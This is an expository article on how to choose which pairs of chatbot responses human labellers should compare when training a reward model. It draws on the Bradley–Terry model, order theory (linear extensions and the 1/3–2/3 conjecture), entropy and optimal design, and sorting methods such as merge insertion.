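# Choosing which comparisons to show human labellers when training a reward model

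## Reward models, comparisons and what is left ambiguous

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Given two responses to the same prompt, it predicts that people will tend to prefer the one with the higher score. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this training method, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use the scores to pick the best of several responses or to choose which responses to include in a training set.

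The scores have to come from human judgement, usually in the form of comparisons. A labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better, and that answer is the label. The standard reason, given by Zhao and Jun (2026) in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, is that people find it easier to compare two things than to give one an absolute score, and they do it more reliably. A developer can generate far more pairs than people can label, so a person or an algorithm must choose which pairs the labellers see.

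### How a reward model learns from pairs

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the common construction. Engineers take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer, and attach a new layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. To fit that number to labels they need an assumption about how scores turn into choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

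$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. If the two rewards are equal, this probability is 50 percent. If they differ by 1, the labeller has a 73 percent chance of preferring the response with the higher reward. This chance rises to 88 percent for a difference of 2 and 98 percent for a difference of 4.

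Training then looks for the scores under which the labels actually collected would have been most probable. Write $y_{w,i}$ for the response that won comparison $i$ and $y_{l,i}$ for the one that lost. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Training on a label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The update is weighted by the probability the model had given to the opposite label. If the model had given the winner a 95 percent chance of winning, the weight is 0.05; if it had given the winner 5 percent, the weight is 0.95. A label that the current model could have predicted therefore changes it very little, but costs as much as any other.

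The cost of a label depends on who provides it. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) relies on an earlier estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for one human-annotated example, against $0.001 to $0.01 for one annotated by a language model. Compute is cheaper still. The same paper reports fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. Eight responses to one prompt make 28 pairs, so 10,000 such prompts make 280,000 pairs, which would cost $140,000 to $280,000 to label at the human price. Specialist work, such as judging medical answers, would presumably cost much more. The price per label also leaves out the overhead of buying labels from a vendor. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a handbook that shares its title with the survey, treats a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. The labels arrive in weekly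 batches over perhaps six weeks, and buyers throw out much of the early material for poor quality. Many teams avoid this expense and overhead by using labels from AI models instead.

### Partial orders, linear extensions and entropy

Many of those 280,000 labels would be redundant. If people prefer A to B and B to C, and their preferences are consistent, labellers don't need to compare A and C. In order theory, the mathematics of rankings, a partial order is a set of items in which some pairs have a fixed ranking and others do not yet, and if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. A linear extension is a complete ranking of the items that agrees with the partial order. Mathematicians write $e(P)$ for the number of linear extensions of a partial order $P$.

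Take four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D. Two labels have come in: A is above B, and C is above D. Four items have 24 possible rankings, and six of them agree with both labels. Written from best to worst, they are

ABCD, ACBD, ACDB, CABD, CADB, CDAB.

Four pairs remain open. If the labeller next compares A with C, either answer leaves three rankings, because A is above C in the first three and below it in the last three. Preferring A would also place A above D without another label, because C is already above D. If the labeller compares A with D instead, the split is uneven, because A is above D in every ranking except CDAB. Preferring D would therefore determine the full ranking, while preferring A would rule out only CDAB. Comparing B with D also splits the six rankings three to three, and comparing B with C splits them five to one.

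*Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements* (2026) writes the share of rankings that put $x$ before $y$ as $e(P+xy)/e(P)$, where $P+xy$ is the partial order $P$ after adding the answer that $x$ comes before $y$ and everything it implies. The split of a pair is the smaller of its two shares, which is 3/6 for A against C and 1/6 for A against D. The balance constant $\delta(P)$ is the largest split of any pair, here 1/2. A long-standing conjecture holds that $\delta(P)$ is at least 1/3 whenever the order of some pair is still undecided. *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture* (Aires, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proves the first general improvement towards this bound in over thirty years.

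Counting treats all six rankings as equally likely, but entropy can also be used when they are not. For possibilities with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. It is zero when one possibility is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Six equally likely rankings have an entropy of $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits. The label on A against C reduces this to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$, a fall of exactly one bit, which is the largest average fall a two-way answer can produce. The label on A against D reduces it by 0.65 bits on average. With equal probabilities, then, the better pair is the same whether it is chosen by entropy or by counting.

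### Three measures that can disagree

Ambiguity is whatever the labels so far leave undecided. It has at least three reasonable measures: the number of rankings still possible, the entropy of the posterior over reward functions (the probability distribution that remains after the labels seen so far), and the expected error of the estimated rewards. These measures stop agreeing once some possibilities are more likely than others, and they disagree further once the size of the gaps between rewards matters as well as their order.

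The four responses are enough to distinguish all three. Suppose labels on similar prompts have narrowed the field to six candidate reward functions, one for each ranking. The candidate that ranks the responses CDAB has probability 1/2, and the other five have probability 1/10 each. Every candidate except ABCD assigns rewards of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, from best response to worst. ABCD assigns 6, 5, −5 and −6. If the four rewards are estimated by the probability-weighted average of the candidates, the expected squared error, summed over the four responses, is 14.7. For simplicity, assume the labeller never makes a mistake.

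| Pair shown | Rankings on each side | Probability on each side | Expected fall in entropy | Expected squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 3 and 3 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.88 bits | 8.1 |
| B and D | 3 and 3 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.88 bits | 8.1 |
| A and D | 5 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 10.2 |
| B and C | 1 and 5 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 1.5 |

By the count, the best pair is A and C or, equally, B and D. By entropy, it is A and D, which splits the rankings 5–1 but the probability evenly. By squared error, it is B and C, which is the worst pair by entropy and tied for worst by the count. The labeller will almost certainly prefer C, but the answer shows whether the ten-point gap exists, and uncertainty about that accounts for nearly all of the error.

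The same conflict shows up in confidence intervals. Zhao and Jun consider a pair whose reward difference has a wide interval lying entirely above zero, and another whose interval is narrower but includes zero. The size of the first difference is very uncertain but its sign is settled, while the sign of the second is still uncertain. Two standard criteria from the statistics of experimental design depend only on width. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any prediction, and D-optimal design minimises the volume of the region that probably contains the true parameters. Zhao and Jun object that following these criteria can use up labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. The objection is sound if the aim is to name the winner of every pair, but it has less force if somebody will later use the size of the difference.

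Reducing entropy and reducing error can also coincide. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics* that the entropy of a Gaussian posterior depends on the covariance matrix only through the logarithm of its determinant, so reducing the entropy is equivalent to following a D-optimal design. The six-candidate posterior in the table is very far from Gaussian. How often real reward models resemble either case is an empirical question.

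### What more comparisons cannot settle

Some ambiguity remains however many labels are collected, because Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the differences between them nor the probability of any label. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for training a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, states this as a lemma: two reward functions that differ only by some function $f(x)$ of the prompt imply the same preferences. A second lemma states that the two functions also lead to the same best policy (in effect, the same trained language model) under the usual RLHF objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model.

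The free constant matters when someone compares scores across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled four responses to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30 percent with the highest scores, as a developer might when filtering training data. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of some reference responses to the same prompt. This subtraction cannot change any ranking within a prompt, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In a separate experiment, they trained small reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the models without it ranked pairs within a prompt slightly better (76.1 percent correct against 75.3) but selected a set rated 0.118 points lower. The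 better selection came from adding absolute ratings, which are a different kind of data from comparisons. No choice of pairs within prompts can tie the constants together, but comparisons between responses to different prompts, which Shen and colleagues allow in their formulation, could in principle do so and leave only one constant for the whole dataset.

Labels without noise leave even more ambiguity. A labeller who always picks the better response gives identical answers whether the rewards are 3, 2, 1, 0 or 300, 2, 1, 0, so perfect labels fix the order but give no direct information about the gaps. In the table above, the label on B and C reduced the error only because the posterior already linked B ranking above C to a gap of ten points. A reward is partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well even with infinitely many observations. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts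 and colleagues (2022) work out this kind of limit for many sources of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They study sequential decision-making, where a labeller compares stretches of behaviour, and show that noisy comparisons can constrain the reward more tightly than noiseless ones.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a known formula for labeller noise, so we can infer the size of a reward difference from how often labellers choose the lower-reward response. If they prefer one response 88 times in 100, inverting the formula gives a difference of $\log(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$. This works only with many labels, on the same pair or on pairs that the model treats alike, and only if the noise follows the assumed formula. Skalse and colleagues stress both conditions, and doubt that real data will ever meet the second one perfectly. The difference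 is also measured relative to how noisy the labellers are, since doubling every reward while halving their sensitivity to differences leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Whether leftover ambiguity does any harm depends on what the reward model is for. Skalse and colleagues call it tolerable when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) takes the same view of earlier work, in which many researchers could safely ignore the problem until they tried to use a learned reward in a new environment. For language models, picking the best of several responses to one prompt requires only the order of their rewards. RLHF also requires the sizes of the differences between rewards, because the objective weighs a gain in reward against the penalty for drifting from the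 starting model. Filtering a pool of responses across prompts also requires the constant added to the rewards for each prompt. This is some reason to decide how a reward model will be used before choosing a measure of ambiguity, and with it a rule for choosing comparisons.

### Four positions on the next comparison

Order theorists who study sorting from partial information would show the pair whose two possible labels split the remaining rankings most evenly. Bayesians would show the pair with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose label is expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior most. Statisticians in experimental design would choose the pair, or batch of pairs, that most reduces the error of the estimated reward. Another option is to choose pairs at random, which saves the effort of selecting them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random choice with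 an uncertainty-based rule on the same labelling budget.

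## Order theory: show the pair that splits the remaining rankings most evenly

Order theorists treat the choice of comparisons as a sorting problem. One labeller has a complete ranking of the responses to a prompt in mind and answers every question in agreement with it. The aim is to recover that ranking with as few questions as possible. Each label eliminates the rankings that contradict it, and since nobody knows the answer beforehand, the cautious choice is the pair whose less helpful answer still eliminates the most. That is the pair with the most even split. (If labels are noisy, an answer makes some rankings less likely but eliminates none.)

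### What the rule can guarantee

For any pair, at least one of the two possible answers leaves half or more of the remaining rankings. If the labeller gives that answer every time, at least $e(P)/2^k$ rankings remain after $k$ comparisons. Only one may remain at the end, so no method can guarantee finishing in fewer than $\log_2 e(P)$ comparisons. The four responses A, B, C and D had six possible rankings left, and $\log_2 6$ is more than 2, so no method can guarantee ranking them with only two more labels.

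For an upper bound, suppose that every partial order with an undecided pair offers some pair with a split of at least $\delta$. Showing that pair leaves at most a share $1-\delta$ of the rankings, whichever answer comes back. After $k$ such comparisons at most $(1-\delta)^k e(P)$ rankings remain, so about

$$\frac{\log_2 e(P)}{\log_2 \frac{1}{1-\delta}}$$

comparisons suffice. The denominator is 1 for a perfectly even split and smaller for any other. Its reciprocal is the multiplier, the factor by which this guarantee exceeds the lower bound.

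| Guaranteed split $\delta$ | Multiplier, worst case | Multiplier, on average | Worst case for eight unranked responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (not always possible) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16 |
| 1/3 | 1.71 | 1.09 | about 26 |
| 0.2764 | 2.14 | 1.18 | about 33 |
| 3/11 ≈ 0.2727 | 2.18 | 1.18 | about 33 |

The average column assumes that each remaining ranking is equally likely to be the labeller's. A label on a pair with a split of 1/3 then removes 0.92 bits of entropy on average, so the expected number of labels is at most $\log_2 e(P)/0.92$. A developer who buys labels for thousands of prompts will pay closer to the average than to the worst case, and the difference between a split of 1/3 and one of 0.2764 has a fairly small effect on the average.

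In the last column, the guarantee for 0.2764 allows more comparisons than the 28 needed to show every pair of eight responses. That guarantee covers every partial order a developer might start from, and eight unranked responses are an easy case. A developer can rank them with at most 17 comparisons by inserting them one at a time into a growing list, comparing each new response with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. For 10,000 prompts with eight responses each, this takes at most 170,000 labels instead of 280,000, and no method can guarantee fewer than 160,000. The saving grows with the number of responses per prompt. For 100 responses, insertion takes at most 573 of the 4,950 possible labels, and the lower bound is 525.

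*Balancing Pairs and the Cross Product Conjecture* (Brightwell, Felsner and Trotter, 1995) cites Michael Fredman's result that $\log_2 e(P) + 2n$ comparisons are enough to finish sorting any partial order on $n$ items. The multipliers in the table therefore matter mainly for partial orders that are already almost sorted, where $\log_2 e(P)$ is small compared with $n$.

### The 1/3–2/3 conjecture

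The 1/3–2/3 conjecture is that the minimum of $\delta(P)$ over finite partial orders is 1/3. Brightwell's 1999 survey, *Balanced pairs in partial orders*, credits it to a 1968 paper by Sergey Kislitsyn. Fredman proposed it again around 1975, and Nathan Linial did so some years later. All three arrived at it while studying sorting.

No constant above 1/3 holds for every partial order, as the four responses show. Suppose the labeller compares A with C and prefers A. Three rankings remain, ABCD, ACBD and ACDB, and the only undecided pairs are B with C and B with D. Comparing B with C separates ABCD from the other two rankings, and comparing B with D separates ACDB from the other two, so the best split is 1/3. The uneven split adds no labels in the worst case, because two more labels are always enough to finish the ranking. That brings the total since the start of the example to three, the minimum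 that the lower bound permits.

The conjecture applies only to linear extensions. An arbitrary set of rankings may have no pair that splits it evenly, so it matters that only the labels so far determine which rankings remain.

Mathematicians have proved the conjecture for many families of partial orders, and some of the families listed by Aires and colleagues come up naturally in labelling. Linial proved it for width two, which includes merging two ranked lists. Imed Zaguia proved it for partial orders whose cover graph is a forest, meaning a graph without loops. The cover graph links each item to those directly above and below it. Labels produce a forest as long as nobody compares two responses that earlier labels already connect, directly or through other responses. The first labels on a fresh prompt often meet this condition, and as many as $n-1$ labels on $n$ responses can, so the 1/3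 guarantee is already proven for much of the early labelling.

### How mathematicians prove that a fair split exists

In 1984, Jeff Kahn and Michael Saks gave the first proof that some positive constant works for every partial order. Their constant was 3/11, and nearly all later work builds on their method. They start from an item's mean position, $h(x)$, which is its average place over all the remaining rankings. In the four-response example, before the label on A and C, A and C both have a mean position of 5/3, and B and D both have a mean position of 10/3. These two pairs with equal mean positions are the only pairs that split the six rankings three to three.

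Until the ranking is complete, some pair $x$ and $y$ satisfies $0 \le h(y)-h(x) < 1$, even if no two mean positions are equal. If every neighbouring pair in the list of mean positions were at least 1 apart, the means would be exactly $1, 2, \dots, n$, and the ranking would be complete. The labels so far cannot have settled the order of $x$ and $y$, because an item that is always below another has a mean position at least 1 lower down.

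Kahn and Saks then show that such a pair cannot be very lopsided. Let $a_i$ be the share of rankings with $y$ exactly $i$ places below $x$, and $b_i$ the share with $x$ exactly $i$ places below $y$. The gap in mean positions is

$$h(y)-h(x) = \sum_i i\,a_i - \sum_i i\,b_i < 1.$$

Suppose $y$ is above $x$ in only a small share $B = \sum_i b_i$ of the rankings. The $a_i$ then add up to nearly 1, and most of that total would have to come from $a_1$ to keep the gap below 1. This is impossible because $a_1$ is also small. Swapping $x$ and $y$ when they are adjacent turns a ranking with $y$ directly below $x$ into one with $x$ directly below $y$, so $a_1 = b_1 \le B$.

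The argument could still fail if a few rankings placed $x$ so far below $y$ that they pulled the average gap back under 1. Kahn and Saks rule this out using log-concavity, which for the $b_i$ means $b_{i+1}^2 \ge b_i b_{i+2}$, so each term is at least the geometric mean of its neighbours. Such a sequence can have a long, heavy tail only if its first term is small. If $b_1$ is small then so is $a_1$, and similar inequalities stop the later $a_i$ from rising quickly, which puts $y$ far below $x$ in the other rankings. The worst case that satisfies all the inequalities has $a_1=b_1=3/11$, $a_2=4/11$ and $a_3=1/11$, where the average gap is exactly 1. The log-concavity follows from the Alexandrov–Fenchel inequalities, which concern volumes of convex bodies.

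Their argument cannot give more than 3/11, because there is a partial order on six items with a pair whose mean positions differ by exactly 1 and whose split is exactly 3/11. Brightwell and colleagues therefore looked at three items at once, choosing $x$, $y$ and $z$ with $h(x) \le h(y) \le h(z) \le h(x)+2$. They also proved a new inequality. Write $p(i,j)$ for the share of rankings in which $y$ is $i$ places below $x$ and $z$ is $j$ places below $y$. Then

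$$p(1,1)\,p(2,2) \le p(1,2)\,p(2,1).$$

With this they showed that either a pair among the three has a split of at least 1/3, or the splits of $x$ with $y$ and of $y$ with $z$ add up to at least $(5-\sqrt5)/5$. In the second case, the larger split is at least $(5-\sqrt5)/10 \approx 0.2764$. This improved on 3/11 by less than 0.004, and nobody proved a better general bound for the next thirty years.

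### The infinite order behind the thirty-year gap

The reason is an infinite example that Brightwell and Trotter had found independently. Its items are $\dots, x_{-1}, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$, with no first or last one, and $x_i$ is above $x_j$ whenever $j \ge i+2$. Each item's order is therefore undecided only against its two immediate neighbours. Any three consecutive items are arranged like C, B and D in the tight example, where B can move past either of the others.

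Every ranking of a finite stretch comes from the standard order by swapping some neighbours, with no item in more than one swap. The number of ways to do this is a Fibonacci number, so it grows by a factor close to the golden ratio, $\varphi \approx 1.618$, with each extra item. Far from the ends, a given pair of neighbours is swapped in a share $1/(\sqrt5\,\varphi) \approx 0.2764$ of the rankings, which equals the bound of Brightwell and colleagues. At either end of a finite stretch, the last pair is swapped in about 0.382 of the rankings, which is more than 1/3. The infinite order has no ends, so every undecided pair has a split of 0.2764 and the 1/3–2/3 conjecture fails for it.

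All the inequalities in the 1995 proof also hold for infinite orders of this kind, so no combination of them could give more than 0.2764. Any improvement had to use the fact that a finite list has an end.

A proof of the full conjecture would lower the worst-case bound on the number of labels by less than one percent, because Brightwell and colleagues also analysed two comparisons together in their 1995 paper. If neither $x$ with $y$ nor $y$ with $z$ has a split of 1/3, the labeller compares both pairs, and at most $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.447$ of the rankings survive. Two comparisons with splits of exactly 1/3 could leave $4/9 \approx 0.444$. Looking two comparisons ahead lowers the worst-case multiplier to 1.72, and a proof of the full conjecture would lower it to 1.71.

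A finite section of the same order gives a lower bound on the multiplier. When only the relative order of neighbouring items is unknown, sorting $n$ items can take all $n-1$ comparisons, while $\log_2 e(P)$ is only about $0.694n$. No method can therefore guarantee a multiplier below 1.44 for every partial order. Brightwell and colleagues conjectured that 1.44 is the true value.

### Fourteen responses or fewer

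Developers usually work with a modest number of responses per prompt, and the 1/3 guarantee, still a conjecture in general, has been verified for up to fourteen. Earlier computations had covered up to thirteen items. In *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements*, Anish Gupta reports exact calculations for all 1,338,193,159,771 partial orders on fourteen items, counting orders that differ only in item names as one. None has a balance constant below 1/3.

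Only 128 of these partial orders have a balance constant of exactly 1/3. Each is a stack of blocks, one wholly above the next, where a block is either a single item or a copy of the three-item arrangement of B, C and D. So the best split is as poor as 1/3 only when the ranking is finished except for separate groups of three, each with one item still to place. The next-lowest balance constant is 37/106, or about 0.349.

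Gupta also checked a stronger statement, Marcin Peczarski's Gold Partition Conjecture. The conjecture is that one can choose two comparisons in advance so that, whatever the answers, the number of rankings left after the first plus the number left after the second is never more than the number at the start. With the four responses, A against C followed by B against D works. The count goes from 6 to 3 and then to 2 or 1, and $3+2$ is less than 6. Peczarski proved that the conjecture would lower the worst-case multiplier to $1/\log_2\varphi \approx 1.44$, the value that Brightwell and colleagues expected. The check succeeded for every partial order on up to fourteen items, so this multiplier applies to all of them. For eight unranked responses it gives 22 comparisons, more than the 17 that insertion needs, but the multiplier also holds when the developer starts with labels from comparisons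 that somebody else chose.

### Why early comparisons can split almost evenly

The width of a partial order is the size of the largest group of items with no ranking between any two of them. In 1984 Kahn and Saks conjectured that $\delta(P)$ tends to 1/2 as the width grows, which would mean that a partial order with enough mutually unranked items always has a pair that splits the remaining rankings almost evenly. Aires (2026) proved this in September in *Proof of the Kahn–Saks Conjecture*.

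This result matters more for labelling than the exact constant in the general bound, because the width is large before most labels are collected. After $m$ labels on $n$ responses, the responses fall into at least $n-m$ groups with no label linking one group to another. Taking one response from each group gives at least $n-m$ responses, no two of which are ranked against each other. With 100 responses and 40 labels, the width is therefore at least 60. This helps only if the responses belong to the same prompt or labellers also compare responses across prompts.

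The proof followed several partial results. János Komlós showed in 1990 that nearly even splits exist when a fixed fraction of the items have nothing ranked above them. *Balancing Extensions in Posets of Large Width* (Aires and Kahn, 2025) shows that the number of such items only has to grow faster than $\log n$. It also proves that nearly even splits exist in partial orders whose width is a fixed fraction of $n$. A companion paper, *Variance vs. Range for Linear Extensions* (Aires and Kahn, 2025), shows that a narrow partial order has a nearly even split if some item is undecided against enough others.

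Together with Aires's theorem, this shows that in both wide and narrow cases, some pair splits the remaining rankings almost evenly as long as at least one response still has many undecided comparisons. Splits as uneven as 1/3 or 0.35 can be the best available only when every response has few undecided comparisons left, near the end of the sorting.

Aires's proof also shows that a wide enough partial order contains either a group of items whose order is almost completely random, or a group in an almost fixed order plus one more item that is about equally likely to fall in any position relative to them. In the first case, comparing any pair in the group splits the remaining rankings nearly evenly. In the second, comparing the extra item with the middle of the group does so, as in binary insertion sort.

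The search for the most even pair should include responses that are already ranked. Aires and Kahn give an example with a long ranked list and a few unranked responses, the first known to belong among the top two places, the next among the top four, the next among the top eight, and so on. No two unranked responses split the remaining rankings nearly evenly. For two neighbours in this sequence, one is above the other in only about a quarter of the rankings. To get an even split, the labeller has to compare an unranked response with a ranked one about halfway down the range of places the unranked response could take.

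These theorems concern the limit of large width, and Aires doesn't specify how large the width must be. The case of eight responses is easy to check directly. In a knockout tournament, suppose A beats B, C beats D, E beats F and G beats H, then A beats C and E beats G, and finally A beats E. Each of these seven comparisons is between two responses with identical records, so by symmetry each splits the remaining rankings exactly in half. Together they reduce 40,320 rankings to 315. The next comparison can still be nearly even, since B is above G in 147 of the 315 rankings, a split of 0.47.

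### An inequality for finding balanced pairs

Applying the rule exactly requires knowing the split of every pair, which means counting linear extensions. Chan and Pak note in *Linear Extensions of Finite Posets* that this counting is #P-hard in general, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. An inequality in the paper by Aires and colleagues gives a guarantee from two simpler quantities.

Give each of the $n$ items a random number between 0 and 1, keep only the draws that agree with the partial order, with smaller numbers for higher-ranked items, and multiply every number by $n+1$. Call the result $Z_x$ for item $x$. Sorting the items by these numbers produces each remaining ranking equally often, and the average of $Z_x$ is the mean position $h(x)$. Then for any two items

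$$\text{split of } x \text{ and } y \;\ge\; \frac1e - \frac{|h(x)-h(y)|}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $Z_x - Z_y$ and $1/e \approx 0.368$. This $\sigma$ is not quite the standard deviation of the difference in ranks, because $Z_x$ can take any value between 0 and $n+1$, but the two measure the same kind of uncertainty.

The proof uses the log-concave density of the difference $Z_x - Z_y$, which has a single peak and tails that fall at least exponentially fast. Any variable with a log-concave density has probability at least $1/e$ of being above its mean and at least $1/e$ of being below it. If the mean positions are equal, the difference has mean zero, so each ordering of $x$ and $y$ has probability at least $1/e$. If they differ, zero is $|h(x)-h(y)|/\sigma$ standard deviations from the mean. After rescaling to a standard deviation of 1, the density never exceeds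 1, so this shift lowers either probability by at most $|h(x)-h(y)|/\sigma$.

For A and C in the original example, the mean positions are equal, and the inequality guarantees a split of at least 0.368. The true split is 0.5. For A and D, the gap in mean positions and the standard deviation are both 5/3, so the bound is negative and gives no information. The true split is 1/6. The inequality guarantees a split of at least 1/3 only when the gap is less than about 3.5 percent of the standard deviation, and many well-balanced pairs will fail this condition. Its advantage is that a developer can estimate both the gap and the standard deviation from a sample of rankings.

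The inequality also explains why width produces fair splits. In a group of $w$ unranked items, at least one has a position so uncertain that the standard deviation of the difference between its position and any other item's is at least $w/(2\sqrt3)$, or about $0.29w$. If its neighbour in the list of mean positions is close by comparison, the split is near $1/e$ or better. When the mean positions have large gaps, Aires and colleagues find a balanced pair another way. Aires observes that matching mean positions seems unable to guarantee more than about $1/e$, so reaching 1/2 required looking for the random groups and loose items described above.

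### Beyond 0.2764, by a very small margin

To improve on 0.2764, Aires and colleagues combine these results and divide partial orders into three classes. If the width is large, the inequality gives a split above 1/3. If the width is small but some item has many undecided comparisons, the theorem of Aires and Kahn on narrow partial orders gives a split close to 1/2. In the third class, which resembles the infinite example, no item has more than some number $D$ of undecided comparisons.

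For these they use the end of the list. List the items by mean position and consider the first. Its mean position is more than 1 if any other item can come above it, and the excess shows that the list has a boundary. Far from the ends of a long stretch of the infinite example, mean positions match places in the list almost exactly, so there is no such excess to find. Choosing three items near the place with the largest mismatch, they repeat the 1995 argument and gain a little:

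$$\delta(P) > \frac{5-\sqrt5}{10} + \frac{(D+1)^{-3(D+1)}}{12}.$$

Peczarski had already proved the full 1/3 for $D \le 6$. In the smallest new case, $D=7$, the gain is about $2 \times 10^{-23}$. Their result for large width is also impractical because the proof assumes more than $10^{410}$ mutually unranked items, though they did not try to make that number small. These results don't change how many labels to buy, but they do show that finite partial orders are better balanced than the infinite one, which the earlier methods could not establish.

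In the revision dated 30 October 2026, Aires and colleagues treat the 1/3–2/3 conjecture as open. They write that a complete resolution would astonish them and suggest an explicit improvement of about 0.001 as a more realistic next step.

### Majority cycles

Labelling often stops before the ranking is complete, and a developer may then want a provisional ranking. Putting $x$ above $y$ whenever more than half of the remaining rankings do can produce a cycle instead of a ranking, even if every label is correct and comes from one consistent person. For example, most of the remaining rankings may have $x$ above $y$, most may have $y$ above $z$, and most may have $z$ above $x$. This resembles Condorcet's voting paradox, with the remaining rankings as the voters.

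Such cycles are rare in small partial orders. In Gupta's tables, five partial orders on nine items have one. On fourteen items, 478,632,938 do, or about 3.6 in 10,000, up from 2.8 on thirteen. The longest cycle on fourteen items passes through eight of them. These proportions count every partial order once, so cycles could be more or less common among the partial orders that a particular way of choosing comparisons produces.

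Ranking the responses by mean position avoids the problem, because numbers cannot form a cycle. The resulting order sometimes goes against the majority on a pair, but Kahn and Linial proved that if $x$'s mean position is at least as high on the list as $y$'s, then at most $1-1/e$ of the remaining rankings, about 63 percent, put $y$ above $x$.

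## Applying the order-theoretic rule to thousands of prompts

A dataset for training a reward model typically has thousands of prompts with a few responses each, and labellers compare only responses to the same prompt. If the rankings for different prompts are unrelated, the split of a pair depends only on earlier labels for the same prompt, so a developer can apply the rule to each prompt separately.

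### Small sets of responses

With two responses per prompt, the rule doesn't help choose which pair to label. Each prompt has one pair and two possible rankings, so labelling any unlabelled pair in the dataset rules out exactly half of its prompt's rankings. With three responses, the labeller may still need to see all three pairs. With four or more, the labeller can always skip at least one pair.

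| Responses per prompt | All pairs | Comparisons that always suffice | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | none |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 17% |
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 33% |
| 9 | 36 | 19 | 47% |
| 16 | 120 | 46 | 62% |

The third column comes from merge insertion, a sorting method by Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson. For the sets of up to nine responses in the table, it matches the lower bound of $\log_2 n!$ rounded up, so no method can guarantee a full sort with fewer comparisons. *Towards optimal sorting of 16 elements* gives the figure of 46 for sixteen responses.

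For nine responses, labellers first compare four pairs, setting one response aside, and then rank the four winners with five more comparisons. Of the other five responses, the one that lost to the lowest-ranked winner goes at the bottom, and the remaining four are inserted by binary search. The order of insertion matters because, according to the online textbook OpenDSA, a binary search takes three comparisons in a list of four items and also in a list of seven. Merge insertion therefore inserts two of the losers while their lists have at most three items, using two comparisons each, and then the last two responses while their lists have at most seven, using three each. The total is 4 + 5 + 4 + 6 = 19 comparisons.

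Most of this saving comes from skipping pairs whose order earlier labels already imply. Choosing carefully among the remaining pairs matters less in a small set. Suppose each prompt has four responses, all 24 rankings are equally likely, and the budget covers three labels per prompt. A developer who follows the rule compares A with B, C with D, and then the two winners. Each label removes one bit of entropy, or three bits in total. Three different pairs drawn at random remove 2.77 bits on average, only 8 percent less.

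### When responses share features

Treating each prompt separately ignores the features that responses to different prompts share, such as length, tone, or the thousands of numbers that a language model computes from the text. A reward model can score responses to a new prompt because they share these features with responses it was trained on. Shared features also make many combinations of rankings impossible.

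Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, measured how much this helps. They represent $n$ items as points in $d$-dimensional space and the labeller's ideal as another point, and assume that the labeller prefers whichever item is closer to the ideal. A label then shows which side of the boundary halfway between two items the ideal is on.

A labeller who cares only about length would rank four responses of 100, 200, 300 and 450 words by how close each is to their ideal length. The halfway points of the six pairs are 150, 200, 250, 275, 325 and 375 words. These divide the possible ideal lengths into seven intervals, each with its own ranking, so only seven of the 24 rankings are possible. Comparing the 200-word and 300-word responses shows whether the ideal length is below 250 words, which leaves either three or four rankings. Two more comparisons are always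 enough to identify the right one, for a total of three, whereas an unrestricted ranking could take five.

In $d$ dimensions, the number of possible rankings of $n$ items grows like $n^{2d}$, or more exactly like $n^{2d}/(2^d d!)$. Specifying one of the $1000!$ unrestricted rankings of 1,000 items takes about 8,500 bits. Specifying one of the rankings possible in ten dimensions takes about 200 bits by the first estimate and about 168 by the second.

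Jamieson and Nowak's method for finding the ranking takes the items in random order and pairs each new item with every earlier one, but asks the labeller only when earlier answers don't already determine the result. Once $k$ items are in place, the chance that a given new pair needs a question is at most a constant times $d/k^2$. The next item forms $k$ such pairs, so placing it takes about $d/k$ questions on average, and adding these up over all the items gives a constant times $d \log n$. Apart from the constant, this matches the lower bound of about $2d\log_2 n$. Here too, the saving comes from skipping questions, since the method never looks for an even split.

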